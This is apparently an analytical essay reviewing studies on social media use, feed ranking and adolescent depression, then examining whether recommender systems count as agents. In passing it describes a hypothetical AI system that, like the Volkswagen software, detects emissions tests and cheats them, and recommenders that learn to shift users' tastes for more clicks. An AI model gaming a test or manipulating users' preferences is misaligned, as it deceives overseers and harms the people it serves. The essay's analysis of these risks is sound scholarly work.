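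In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 11,876 US children, first assessed at nine or ten and then yearly for three years. They compared each child's use in a given year with that child's own usual level, to remove the influence of stable differences such as temperament. Children who used social media more than usual in one year tended to have more depressive symptoms than usual the next. An increase of one standard deviation in use predicted a rise in symptoms of 0.07 standard deviations between the first and second follow-ups, and 0.09 between the second and third. Symptoms did not predict later use, which counts against the idea that the link arose only because unhappy children turned to social media.

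These effects are medium-sized by the conventions for this type of model. But use at the start, when the children averaged about seven minutes a day, did not predict later symptoms, and children who were generally heavy users were no more depressed than light users. Caregivers rated the symptoms and may have missed many of them. A change that the model leaves out, such as bullying at school, could also increase both a child's use and later depressive symptoms.

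*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,195 pupils in Melbourne and compared the social media use they reported at ages 12 to 18 with their mental health a year later. It accounted for bullying, earlier symptoms, parental support, sleep and exercise. High depressive symptoms were more common among pupils who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one hour, by 6.3 in every 100 (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The figures imply that roughly 28 in 100 of the heavier users had high symptoms, compared with 22 in 100 of the lighter users.

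The estimated risks were largest at ages 12 and 13. For girls of that age, the difference in high depressive symptoms was 10.8 per 100, with a wide interval of 2.7 to 18.9. The results for anxiety were inconclusive overall, and those for self-harm showed no clear pattern. About 79 percent of participants had at least one missing answer, which the researchers filled in statistically.

*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) followed about 2,350 London pupils from age 11 or 12 until they were 13 to 15. Pupils who used social media for more than three hours a day at the start had 1.7 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms at follow-up, compared with those who used it for half an hour or less. If 13 percent of the lightest users had such symptoms, about 20 percent of the heaviest users would.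 Symptoms were not clearly more severe among pupils who used social media for between half an hour and two hours a day.

Short sleep and difficulty falling asleep accounted for between 11 and 33 percent of the association in the London study. If that reflects cause and effect, part of the harm comes from when children use their phones rather than which posts they see. However, pupils reported their sleep and social media use at the same time, so poor sleep may have led them to use social media more. The researchers collected the data between 2014 and 2018 and asked about sites such as Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, so the data predate the short-video feeds that now worry critics most.

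Other studies find no link between hours of use and mental health. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study of 10- to 17-year-olds that used a similar method and found no effect in either direction. They also cite a Dutch study in which compulsive use predicted worse mental health a year later, but the frequency of viewing and messaging did not. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* found that symptoms rose among early adolescents who reacted badly to seeing people who seemed better off, but time on social media did not predict this rise. Hours of use may therefore be only a rough measure of what children see and how they respond to it.

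### Asking people to cut down

Random assignment deals with many of these problems, because chance decides who uses social media less. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. People told to cut down or stop had depressive symptoms 0.25 standard deviations lower than people who carried on as usual, after an adjustment for unpublished results. About 60 percent of them would score below the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if cutting down had no effect.

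Results differed considerably between trials, and longer trials did not have clearly larger effects. People know when they have given up Instagram, so some participants may have felt better because they expected to. The average age of participants was 24.

*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four newer preregistered experiments in which psychologists at Carleton University in Canada tested daily social media limits of 30 or 60 minutes on more than 870 young adults and found no benefit. In the first three experiments, participants sent in weekly screenshots of their iPhones' usage records. They had started at nearly three hours of social media a day, and those with a 30-minute cap on their top three apps cut their use by only 12 to 29 minutes. The experiments show that telling young adults to use social media less doesn't help much,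 but they can't show what would have happened if people had complied.

In an influential 2018 experiment, students limited to ten minutes per app reported less loneliness, and those who began with high depression scores reported less depression. As Dolan points out, these students used social media for only about an hour a day to begin with, so the limit required a much smaller cut.

Larger improvements appear in studies with weaker designs. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025), young adults' depressive symptoms fell by 24.8 percent and their anxiety by 16.1 percent after a one-week break. The study had no randomised comparison group. People often volunteer for a detox when they feel unusually bad, so many would have felt better a week later anyway.

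Relatively few trials have included anyone under 18, according to *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the published plan for a new trial among groups of young people who know one another. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes a pilot with 13- to 17-year-olds that the British government paid for in spring 2026. Savanta, a research company, first held 309 interviews with young people and parents. Then, for a month, some families limited each app to 15 minutes a day, some blocked social media from 9pm to 7am, some deleted the apps, and others changed nothing. Families described better sleep, calmer moods and more time together, but also irritability in the first week and a sense of isolation from friends.

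Savanta allocated families according to preference, and some then switched groups, so the differences between groups can't show what the restrictions caused. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, called the pilot a feasibility study. He added that people who volunteer for a restriction tend to say it helped. Stronger evidence should come from the IRL Trial, a randomised trial in Bradford that will restrict use across whole school classes.

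### The dispute over the size of the effect

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Reviewing the book for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects that large and had found a mix of null, small and inconsistent ones. Where studies did find a link over time, she wrote, mental health problems tended to come before heavier or different use. Later findings by Nagata and colleagues suggest the opposite order, at least for children between 9 and 12.

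Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, two psychologists, reported in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his co-author Jean Twenge replied that such figures combine social media with television and games, and girls with boys, and so hide a stronger link among girls who use social media heavily. The two sides' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. The meta-analyses that May and colleagues cite put the correlation between time on social media and depression at 0.11 to 0.17, which is 1 to 3 percent of the variation.

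A cause that explains little of the variation can still affect many people. If the Melbourne estimate is causal, six in every 100 heavy users have high depressive symptoms that they would not otherwise have. Sceptics doubt that it is causal. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that time on social media predicts almost nothing once researchers account for neuroticism, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) dismisses the alarm as a panic. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* also mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it at all. That counts against the view that every hour does damage, but it is compatible with harm from heavy use. The London pupils' symptoms were also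 clearly worse only above three hours.

Haidt also replies that experiments on individuals can't measure a harm to a whole group. A teenager who logs off alone loses touch with friends who are still online, and that loss may cancel out any benefit. This is plausible, since students in the campus experiment would pay for everyone to leave TikTok together. Savanta likewise warns that the isolation in its pilot arose partly because participants were the exception among their friends. Australia's age limit applies to a whole age group at once, so it is closer to what Haidt has in mind than any of the completed trials. His argument makes his position harder to refute, because a null result in an ordinary trial no longer counts for much against it, but trials that restrict whole classes would test it fairly.

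Orben, Przybylski and colleagues reported in 2022 that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls at about 11 to 13 and boys at about 14 to 15. The Melbourne estimates were largest at 12 and 13 for both sexes. Most of the results fit a small average harm from heavy use in early adolescence, but randomised trials at that age have yet to confirm it.

Averages are also a poor measure of rare, severe harm. Suppose one teenager in 100 sees her symptoms rise by two standard deviations and the other 99 are unaffected. The average rises by only 0.02 standard deviations, which most of these studies could not distinguish from zero. A small average effect is therefore consistent with serious injury to some children, though it doesn't show that any particular child's injury came from social media.

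### Experiments that change the ranking

The 2020 experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the American election also measured their political attitudes and polarisation. Guess and colleagues, who published the results in 2023, found no detectable change in either.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suggest a reason why turning off a ranking may have so little measurable effect. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led users to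 follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. Neither switch significantly changed well-being.

If a ranked feed has led a girl to follow a dozen dieting accounts, a chronological feed would keep showing her their posts. An experiment that only removes the ranking could therefore miss harm that the ranking had already caused. A better experiment would start with new users.

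Re-ordering posts can also affect feelings quickly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. For ten days, 1,256 participants saw more or fewer of these posts. Seeing more of them immediately increased anger and sadness. The app and its scrolling stayed the same, so the order of the posts must have made the difference. The finding agrees with the earlier Twitter study, in which people felt angrier after reading tweets chosen by the ranking. However, a few minutes of sadness is much less serious than depression, and political hostility isn't the content that most worries parents.

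The longest of these experiments did measure mental health. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed most participants' feeds in one of five ways, such as promoting constructive posts, demoting insults or adding reliable news. Taken together, the five alternative rankings reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations and had no effect on well-being. The extension couldn't alter what people saw on their phones, where teenagers do much of their scrolling, and none of the rankings targeted content about dieting, self-harm or appearance. The result is evidence against a large effect of political content on adults' well-being, but we can infer very little from it about how ranking affects young teenagers on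 Instagram.

An experiment in India bears more directly on the worry about rabbit holes, although it concerned hatred of Muslims. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform that replaced personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for two million users. Over a month, the average user saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts and spent 35 percent less time on the platform.

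The average combines opposite effects on different users. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content would have seen 38 toxic posts under the normal ranking, and the random feed cut that by 49 percent. For those who had seen the least, it raised the number from 10 to 13. Personalised ranking had been showing more of this material to people who engaged with it and less to others. If self-harm content follows the same pattern, a random feed would show less of it to a girl who has begun to engage with it, but somewhat more of her classmates would see an occasional post.

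Kalra also found that users kept their tastes. They were 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they did see one, and those most affected reported spending more time on other apps. Their political attitudes barely changed. This suggests that the ranking mainly met existing demand, but a month may be too short for tastes to change, and adults' prejudices may be more settled than a child's view of her own body. Audits with test accounts can measure how fast a feed fills with harmful posts, but not how those posts affect a child.

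Ranking might also harm minors by keeping them on the app for longer. Removing it cut time spent by 10 percent (Instagram) to 35 percent (the Indian platform). If teenagers responded similarly, a teenager who used social media for three hours a day would still use it for 2 to 2.7 hours, around or above the threshold for the heaviest users in Melbourne. So even if hours were all that mattered, removing ranking would probably prevent only part of the harm.

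### Trials of interface features

Trials of interface features are smaller and rarer, and few remove the feature. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the removal of autoplay with 76 American adults. Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. Half of the participants, chosen at random, turned this off for 10 to 17 days. They watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the other half, their sessions were 17 minutes shorter, and they took about 24 seconds longer between episodes.

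Netflix's recommendations worked as before, so an interface feature can lengthen use by itself. The study measured viewing rather than mental health, and participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. The figure also does not apply directly to TikTok, where users already swipe to reach each new video. Swiping is so easy that removing autoplay there might change less.

Researchers studying infinite scroll usually add an obstacle and leave the endless feed in place. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) tests small interruptions meant to prevent mindless scrolling. People ignore weak interruptions and abandon tools that annoy them, so *Can't Stop* (2026) examines interruptions that become harder to ignore the longer someone scrolls.

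*Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) followed 72 users for a week and found that people responded more slowly to interruptions in their scrolling when they were at home in a low mood. Sleepy people resented the interruptions less. If teenagers behave the same way, a prompt to stop may work poorly for an unhappy teenager at home but annoy a sleepy one less. These studies measure scrolling and irritation, so they don't show whether a feed that ended after twenty posts would improve anyone's mental health.

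The evidence on like counts from outside the companies is even thinner. Instagram's internal study of hidden likes is more informative than most public work. Vaswani and Carolan (2025) tested whether hiding likes changes how long people watch Reels, but recruited only nine participants.

No comparable trial appears to have tested switching off social media notifications for minors, so the best evidence is indirect. Families in the British pilot reported the most consistent improvements in sleep from the overnight curfew, and sleep partly accounted for the association in London. Both findings are consistent with night-time use causing some of the harm, but neither distinguishes between notifications that wake children, feeds that keep them awake and conversations they don't want to leave.

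### A simulated network without engagement ranking

Some problems might arise even on a platform with no sophisticated recommender. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) investigates this with a minimal social network of language-model agents. Each agent had its own persona and could post, repost and follow others. No ranking algorithm predicted what each agent would engage with.

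Three familiar problems appeared anyway. Agents mostly followed others like themselves, a small elite received most of the attention, and the politically extreme had disproportionate influence. People repost what provokes them, and reposts bring the writer new followers, so the network itself can amplify provocation. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, rankings that favoured posts with appeal across political divides, and hidden engagement counts. The improvements were modest, and some remedies eased one problem but worsened another.

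The simulation shows that engagement ranking isn't necessary for these three problems, at least among such agents. Ranking may still contribute to them on real platforms, where the experiments on X found effects. Language models also learned to imitate people partly from social media text, much of it written under engagement ranking, so the agents may have reproduced habits from ranked platforms in a network without such ranking.

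The problems the simulation reproduced are political, too. A simulated user doesn't lose sleep or compare her body with a stranger's, so researchers can't yet use the method to learn much about the harms alleged for minors. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes a more limited use, in which researchers compare several remedies on simulated users before testing them on people. That would save money, and the final judgement would still rest on human trials.

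### The evidence for each candidate cause

| Candidate cause | Best study | Population | Effect | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use overall | Vijayakumar and colleagues | 1,195 pupils in Melbourne, aged 12–18 | 6.3 more per 100 with high depressive symptoms a year later, at over 2 hours a day compared with under 1 hour | Whether use is the cause, and which part of it |
| Use that people can cut | May and colleagues | 1,491 people in ten trials, average age 24 | Depressive symptoms 0.25 standard deviations lower | Effects on under-18s, and on whole friendship groups |
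| Ranking, through mood and well-being | Stray, Baker and colleagues | 9,386 American adults on computers | No effect on well-being | Effects of appearance or self-harm content on teenagers' phones |
| Ranking, through exposure | Kalra | 2 million users in India given a random feed | 27 percent fewer toxic posts seen; 35 percent less time spent | Whether self-harm content follows the same pattern |
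| Autoplay | *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* | 76 American adults | 21 fewer minutes a day with autoplay off | Effects on mental health, on minors and on short-video apps |
| Infinite scroll | Meinhardt and colleagues | 72 users over one week | Slower response to interruptions at home in a low mood | What happens when a feed ends |
| Like counts | Instagram's internal study | Instagram users | 2 percent fewer reports of negative comparison; no change in general well-being | Effects on the teenagers most prone to comparison |
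| Notifications | No comparable trial | – | – | Whether they cost minors sleep, and how much |
| The social network itself | Larooij and Törnberg | Simulated users | Three political problems without engagement ranking | Whether real users, and minors in particular, behave like the simulated ones |

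## What it means to call a recommender an agent

Researchers can measure how a ranked feed affects people without deciding whether the software behind it is an agent. They do have to decide if they want to explain the harm by machine agency, because on that explanation the harm comes from a system that pursues a goal by means nobody specified. Philosophers and computer scientists define agents in several ways, and the same recommender can be an agent under one definition but not another.

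### Prediction, adaptation and degrees of agency

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this when they predict that a chess computer will leave a knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it.

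Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. The stance must also give us predictive power that we would otherwise lack, as it does with people, animals and chess computers. Dennett notes that without this condition, even a lectern could count as an agent that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. The prediction that it will stay put is always right, but we could make it without the stance. A thermostat is a borderline case. It is handy to say that it "believes" the room is too cold, but an engineer who understands the device can predict its behaviour without saying so.

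This seems to make agency depend on who is looking. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) accepts that consequence and formalises it with an artificial observer that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, one treating it as an agent and the other as a mere device. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise takes Dennett to mean, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is an agent. Dennett's own view is less relativist. He writes that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. On his view, engineers who never thought of their recommender as seeking clicks could miss a real pattern in what it does.

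*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces prediction with a causal test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

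The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the intended side only three times in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it starts going left.

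Under this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once engineers freeze it. They consider this an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

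*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that give an algorithmic system more agency, especially in combination, without trying to draw a line between agents and other things. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without its designers spelling out how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead. For example, a system that finds the papers and writes a literature review when given only the topic has more agency than a search engine, which leaves its user to choose and read the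 papers.

### What the word leaves out

None of these accounts requires consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* and calls it functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not whether the system experiences anything. The paper also observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to one another.

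Moral agency is a separate matter. A moral agent can be held to rules and blamed for breaking them. A mouse can adapt to the position of the cheese without being morally responsible for what it does. Chan and colleagues state that their paper is not about moral agency.

Automation, on the other hand, is too weak a criterion for agency. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) gives the example of a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. It runs without human help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance. Chan and colleagues similarly regard many factory robots as highly autonomous but not as agents. Autoplay is also automated without being an agent. It still lengthened viewing in the Netflix experiment, so software can contribute to compulsive use without being an agent in any sense.

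### The accounts applied to feeds

The table applies the three accounts to six cases. Dennett discusses the thermostat, and Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, the reinforcement learner and a firm. The other entries follow from the definitions.

| System | Does the intentional stance help to predict it? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Which of the four characteristics does it have? |
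|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly; an engineer doesn't need it | Not alone; yes, together with its designers | Direct impact and a narrow goal |
| Chronological feed | No; "newest first" predicts everything | No | Direct impact |
| Fixed click predictor | A little; the formula predicts the order exactly | Not between updates; yes, with retraining, as far as clicks are concerned | Direct impact, a goal and some underspecification |
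| Bandit | Yes; it explains why the system tries uncertain posts | Yes, while it keeps learning, as far as clicks are concerned | The same, with more underspecification and little planning |
| Reinforcement learner | Yes; it explains why the system gives up a click now for more later | Yes, during training; generally not once frozen | All four, with planning limited by the discount factor |
| The company | Yes; it predicts changes to the formula itself | Yes | All four by analogy, though the list is meant only for algorithms |

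A plain click predictor passes the adaptation test if its daily retraining counts as part of the system. If people stopped clicking on dieting videos, the next day's model would rank them lower. The test separates simple recommenders from adaptive ones only if we also ask which effects the system adapts to. Kenton and colleagues suggest using the test this way, to distinguish influence that a system happens to have from influence that it exerts in pursuit of a goal.

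In the earlier example, a reinforcement learner chose video D over video C because D, though less likely to get a click, drew the user into a genre that earned more clicks later. Suppose that D no longer changed anyone's tastes. The expected total from showing D would fall from 5.7 clicks to 4.8 (0.3 for D itself and 9 × 0.5 for the later videos), below C's 5.0, and a retrained learner would switch to C. The fixed predictor shows C whether or not D changes tastes. Both systems adapt to clicks, but only the reinforcement learner adapts to its own effect on the user's tastes.

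The distinction is harder to draw when a predictor learns from people whom a recommender has already influenced. An earlier proposal tried to make recommenders safer by having them maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not raise the score. Kenton and colleagues found that the safety of this design depends on how the model is made. If engineers fit it to past behaviour, as is common, the data include clicks people made after recommendations had changed their views. The predicted clicks then partly reflect that change, and the system adapts to how people's opinions shift. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts whether someone will return tomorrow could learn the effect of today's posts on that person, even though nobody built it to plan.

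*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the causal test requires a distinction between ordinary variables and the "mechanisms" that govern them, without saying what makes something a mechanism. As a result, whether essentially the same causal model contains an agent can depend on how it is drawn. The paper adds that the test is theoretical and not easy to apply in practice. To apply it to a commercial recommender, outsiders would also need the company to retrain the system under altered conditions.

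### The company as an agent

The company has the best claim to be an agent on all three accounts. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents, over and above their individual members. Their account is functionalist, as Pauer-Studer (2014) explains. On this account, anything is an agent, whatever it is made of, if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a way of turning the two into action.

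A social media company fits this description quite well. Its dashboards and experiments represent what users are doing, its targets for sessions and daily users are its motivation, and its launch reviews turn the two into product changes. Individual employees may disagree with the result, as Anna Stepanov's attempt to extend a ranking fix at Facebook showed, and a target can remain in place after the people who set it have left.

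Facebook even passed something close to the adaptation test. When its 2018 metric stopped raising sessions, staff relied on it less and pursued the same goal by different means. People at the company made that adjustment, not the ranking formula.

List (2021) explicitly compares companies and AI systems as two kinds of non-human, goal-directed agent that can affect society. If companies are agents, the incentive explanation already explains harm by an agent's pursuit of engagement, namely the company's. Someone defending the agency explanation therefore has to show that the recommender is a second agent, and that its pursuit of engagement adds something the company's pursuit doesn't account for.

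In economics, principal-agent theory describes a principal who delegates a task to an agent with different incentives and information, without telling it how to do the work. For example, an employer might hire a salesperson on commission. Chan and colleagues use the theory to describe people and algorithms. Treating a recommender as a separate agent helps most in explaining harm when its goal differs from its owner's, or when it finds methods that its owner would have rejected. If a recommender maximises return visits in exactly the way its owner wants, we can predict most of its behaviour from the owner's wishes.

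But a difference in goals isn't enough to show that the machine is an agent. A badly chosen measure can drive users away even if the formula does no planning, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

### Three claims behind machine agency

The case for treating a recommender as an agent in its own right rests on three claims about its harmful behaviour: nobody specified it, it can be predicted from the system's goal, and the designers do not fully control it. Almost every recommender fits a weak version of each claim, but far fewer fit a strong version.

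A recommender's behaviour can be unspecified in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, no engineer decides what a particular person sees, such as forty dieting videos for one fourteen-year-old. This is true of even the simplest click predictor, but engineers still specified the reason she sees the videos when they gave watch time or comments a large weight. In the strong sense, nobody specified the method either, as when a system learns that drawing people into a genre gets more clicks later. Facebook's anger problem was unspecified only in the weak sense, because staff had chosen to reward comments heavily.

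How much it helps prediction to call a recommender an agent also depends on the system. "It shows whatever will get the most engagement" correctly predicts a fixed ranking, but anyone who has the formula and the predicted probabilities can calculate the order directly, so calling the ranking an agent adds almost nothing. A large reinforcement learner's strategy, however, is spread across a great many learned numbers that nobody can simply read off. Expecting it to give up a click now for more clicks later may be the best way to predict its behavior. A critic can still reply that this is only a useful way of talking about a mechanical device. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) answers that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is good evidence that it is one.

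Control can mean the power to change or stop a system, or knowing what the system will do. Instagram's engineers can add or remove a term in the ranking formula within hours, but nobody fully knows what a feed that serves hundreds of millions of people will do. Much of the disagreement about machine agency comes from people using "control" in these two senses.

### Do designers control what the software does?

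Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the people who design computational artefacts control their behaviour, and that fear of autonomous machines is therefore misdirected. They accept that software can surprise its makers. A share-trading program, for example, might choose between two tied companies using a random number that no one could have predicted. But people wrote the rule that calls for the random number and decided what the program could buy. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner might learn to avoid Lego bricks, but it cannot fly because its designers didn't give it the parts to do so.

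They apply this even to Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which learned racial slurs from users and posted them. They write that only the content of its tweets was unpredictable, and that it did not learn to do anything new, such as use online banking. They add that its designers might have prevented the slurs by testing for them or watching the chatbot more closely at first.

A recommender can only select and order posts, but that limit offers little reassurance, because the harm that parents allege comes from which posts it selects for whom. It can still fill a girl's feed with self-harm content. The point about testing is stronger. If a company could have found the problem with test accounts before launch, the fact that nobody specified it is a poor excuse.

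The two sides also agree more than their language suggests. Johnson and Verdicchio describe AI research as the design of artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying their course of action, which is almost exactly what Chan and colleagues mean by underspecification. Their conclusions about designers' control differ, but both fit a large recommender. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that designers are in control because they set the limits, while Chan and colleagues conclude that designers are not fully in control because they can't foresee what will happen within those limits.

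*AI, agency and responsibility*, a later paper by Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), goes further towards the other side. It starts from the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers deliberately wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut its emissions only then. On the road, emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that managers replace the engineers with an advanced AI system and ask it to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and that the system arrives at the same cheat by itself.

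Johnson and Verdicchio analyse both versions as "triadic agency", shared between the people who want a goal achieved, the people who design the means, and the artefact that carries it out. For a recommender these would be the executives, the engineers and the ranking software. The software has causal agency because it helps to bring about the result, but only people can have intentions or be responsible. On this account, a machine can find a harmful method that nobody specified, which is the central claim of the agency explanation. Johnson and Verdicchio reject the idea that the machine intended it, but Chan and colleagues don't say that it did.

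### Is AI agency a myth?

Another objection is that the word can mislead people. On the website AI Myths, the researcher Daniel Leufer criticises a headline announcing that AI can now design cities. The researchers behind the story had collected people's opinions of street images and used machine learning to edit the ugly streets to look more like the popular ones. A reader who knew this would probably wonder whose opinions they collected, but few people would think to ask if they believed that an AI had designed the streets by itself. Leufer argues that such language hides human decisions and labour, and that companies could exploit it to avoid liability for what they build.

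The same language is common in writing about social media. "The algorithm pushed it to her" leaves out the people who chose the metric, set the weights and approved the launch. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) dispute the common assumption that a model has agency by itself. They also see an incentive to persuade the public that models are agents, because blame can then shift from companies to opaque software.

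The causal definition gives this worry some support. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model omits a real decision, the method instead labels the variables it directly affects as decisions. So a diagram that shows a feed and its users, but omits the executives who chose what the feed maximises, can make the software appear to be the decision-maker. Adding the executives can remove that appearance.

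Chan and colleagues say they strongly agree with Leufer's concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that recognising a system's agency does not reduce people's responsibility, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who later causes harm. They also argue that people who rule out machine agency will fail to notice when they are handing over their own agency. They cite a survey in which respondents generally held developers, not fictional AI robots, morally responsible, which is some evidence that the public can distinguish machine agency from human responsibility. However, judging a fictional robot in a survey is easier than judging a real company with lawyers and a press office to defend it.

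Part of this dispute is about what the word "agent" means. Leufer attacks the idea of an artificial being that acts of its own accord and from its own desires. Critics quoted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* apply a stricter standard, saying that genuine collaboration requires partners with comparable moral agency or responsibility. Chan and colleagues claim only that some systems reach goals in ways their designers didn't specify. A person can accept that claim and still agree with Leufer that headlines should name the company.

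The argument about losing control is also weaker than it appears, because we can describe the loss without the word "agent". For example, "Meta does not know what its recommender will show a new thirteen-year-old after a month" is a clear warning, and it identifies Meta as the company that ought to find out.

### What the word adds to an explanation

Suppose a company publishes everything about its recommender, including the ranking objective, the training method and how far ahead the system plans. If the recommender is a fixed predictor, calling it an "agent" then explains almost nothing more, because the weights and the predicted behaviours already account for the order of the posts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the harms attributed to social media do not involve algorithms trained to act over long periods.

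The published description of a reinforcement learner gives the reward the engineers chose, but not what the system learned. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a trained agent may not adopt its reward as its own goal. With too little data, a learner rewarded for clicks over a whole month might choose posts much as a simple click predictor does. It might also learn a behavior that earned clicks in training and keep it after users have changed. Calling the system an agent that pursues long-term clicks makes the factual claim that neither of these happened, which could be false.

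That claim also covers situations nobody has seen yet. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, but who miss a real pattern because they don't realise he could have placed the same order in countless other ways. Similarly, someone who lists the videos a recommender has shown may miss that different videos would have served the same goal. The forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends asking how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it is one. It adds that predicting the system's behaviour in new conditions requires further assumptions about how it works inside.

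Engineers could test whether a recommender acts as an agent by blocking one of its routes to the reward. Suppose they remove dieting videos from the pool and retrain a learner that had been using them to draw users into long sessions. If it switches to another genre that also changes users' tastes in a way that lengthens sessions, then calling it an agent predicted behavior that its past choices would not have revealed, and banning one topic at a time will work poorly. If it goes back to showing whichever post is most likely to get a click now, the company can treat the problem as one of content and weights.

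## How an adaptive recommender can learn to change its users

A recommender has an incentive to change people's tastes only if the change later brings it more reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known argument that it would. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that a system built to maximise clicks can find items that people already like, but can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell thought that people with extreme political views click more predictably, and that such a system would therefore tend to make its users more extreme.

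A recommender can get more clicks from a user whose tastes are more predictable, even if her average interest across topics stays the same. Suppose a reader clicks on half of the political stories she sees and half of the sports stories. The system gets 0.5 clicks per story whatever it shows her. If her tastes shift so that she clicks on 90 percent of political stories and 10 percent of sports stories, her average across the two topics is still 50 percent, but the system can now get 0.9 clicks per story by showing her only politics.

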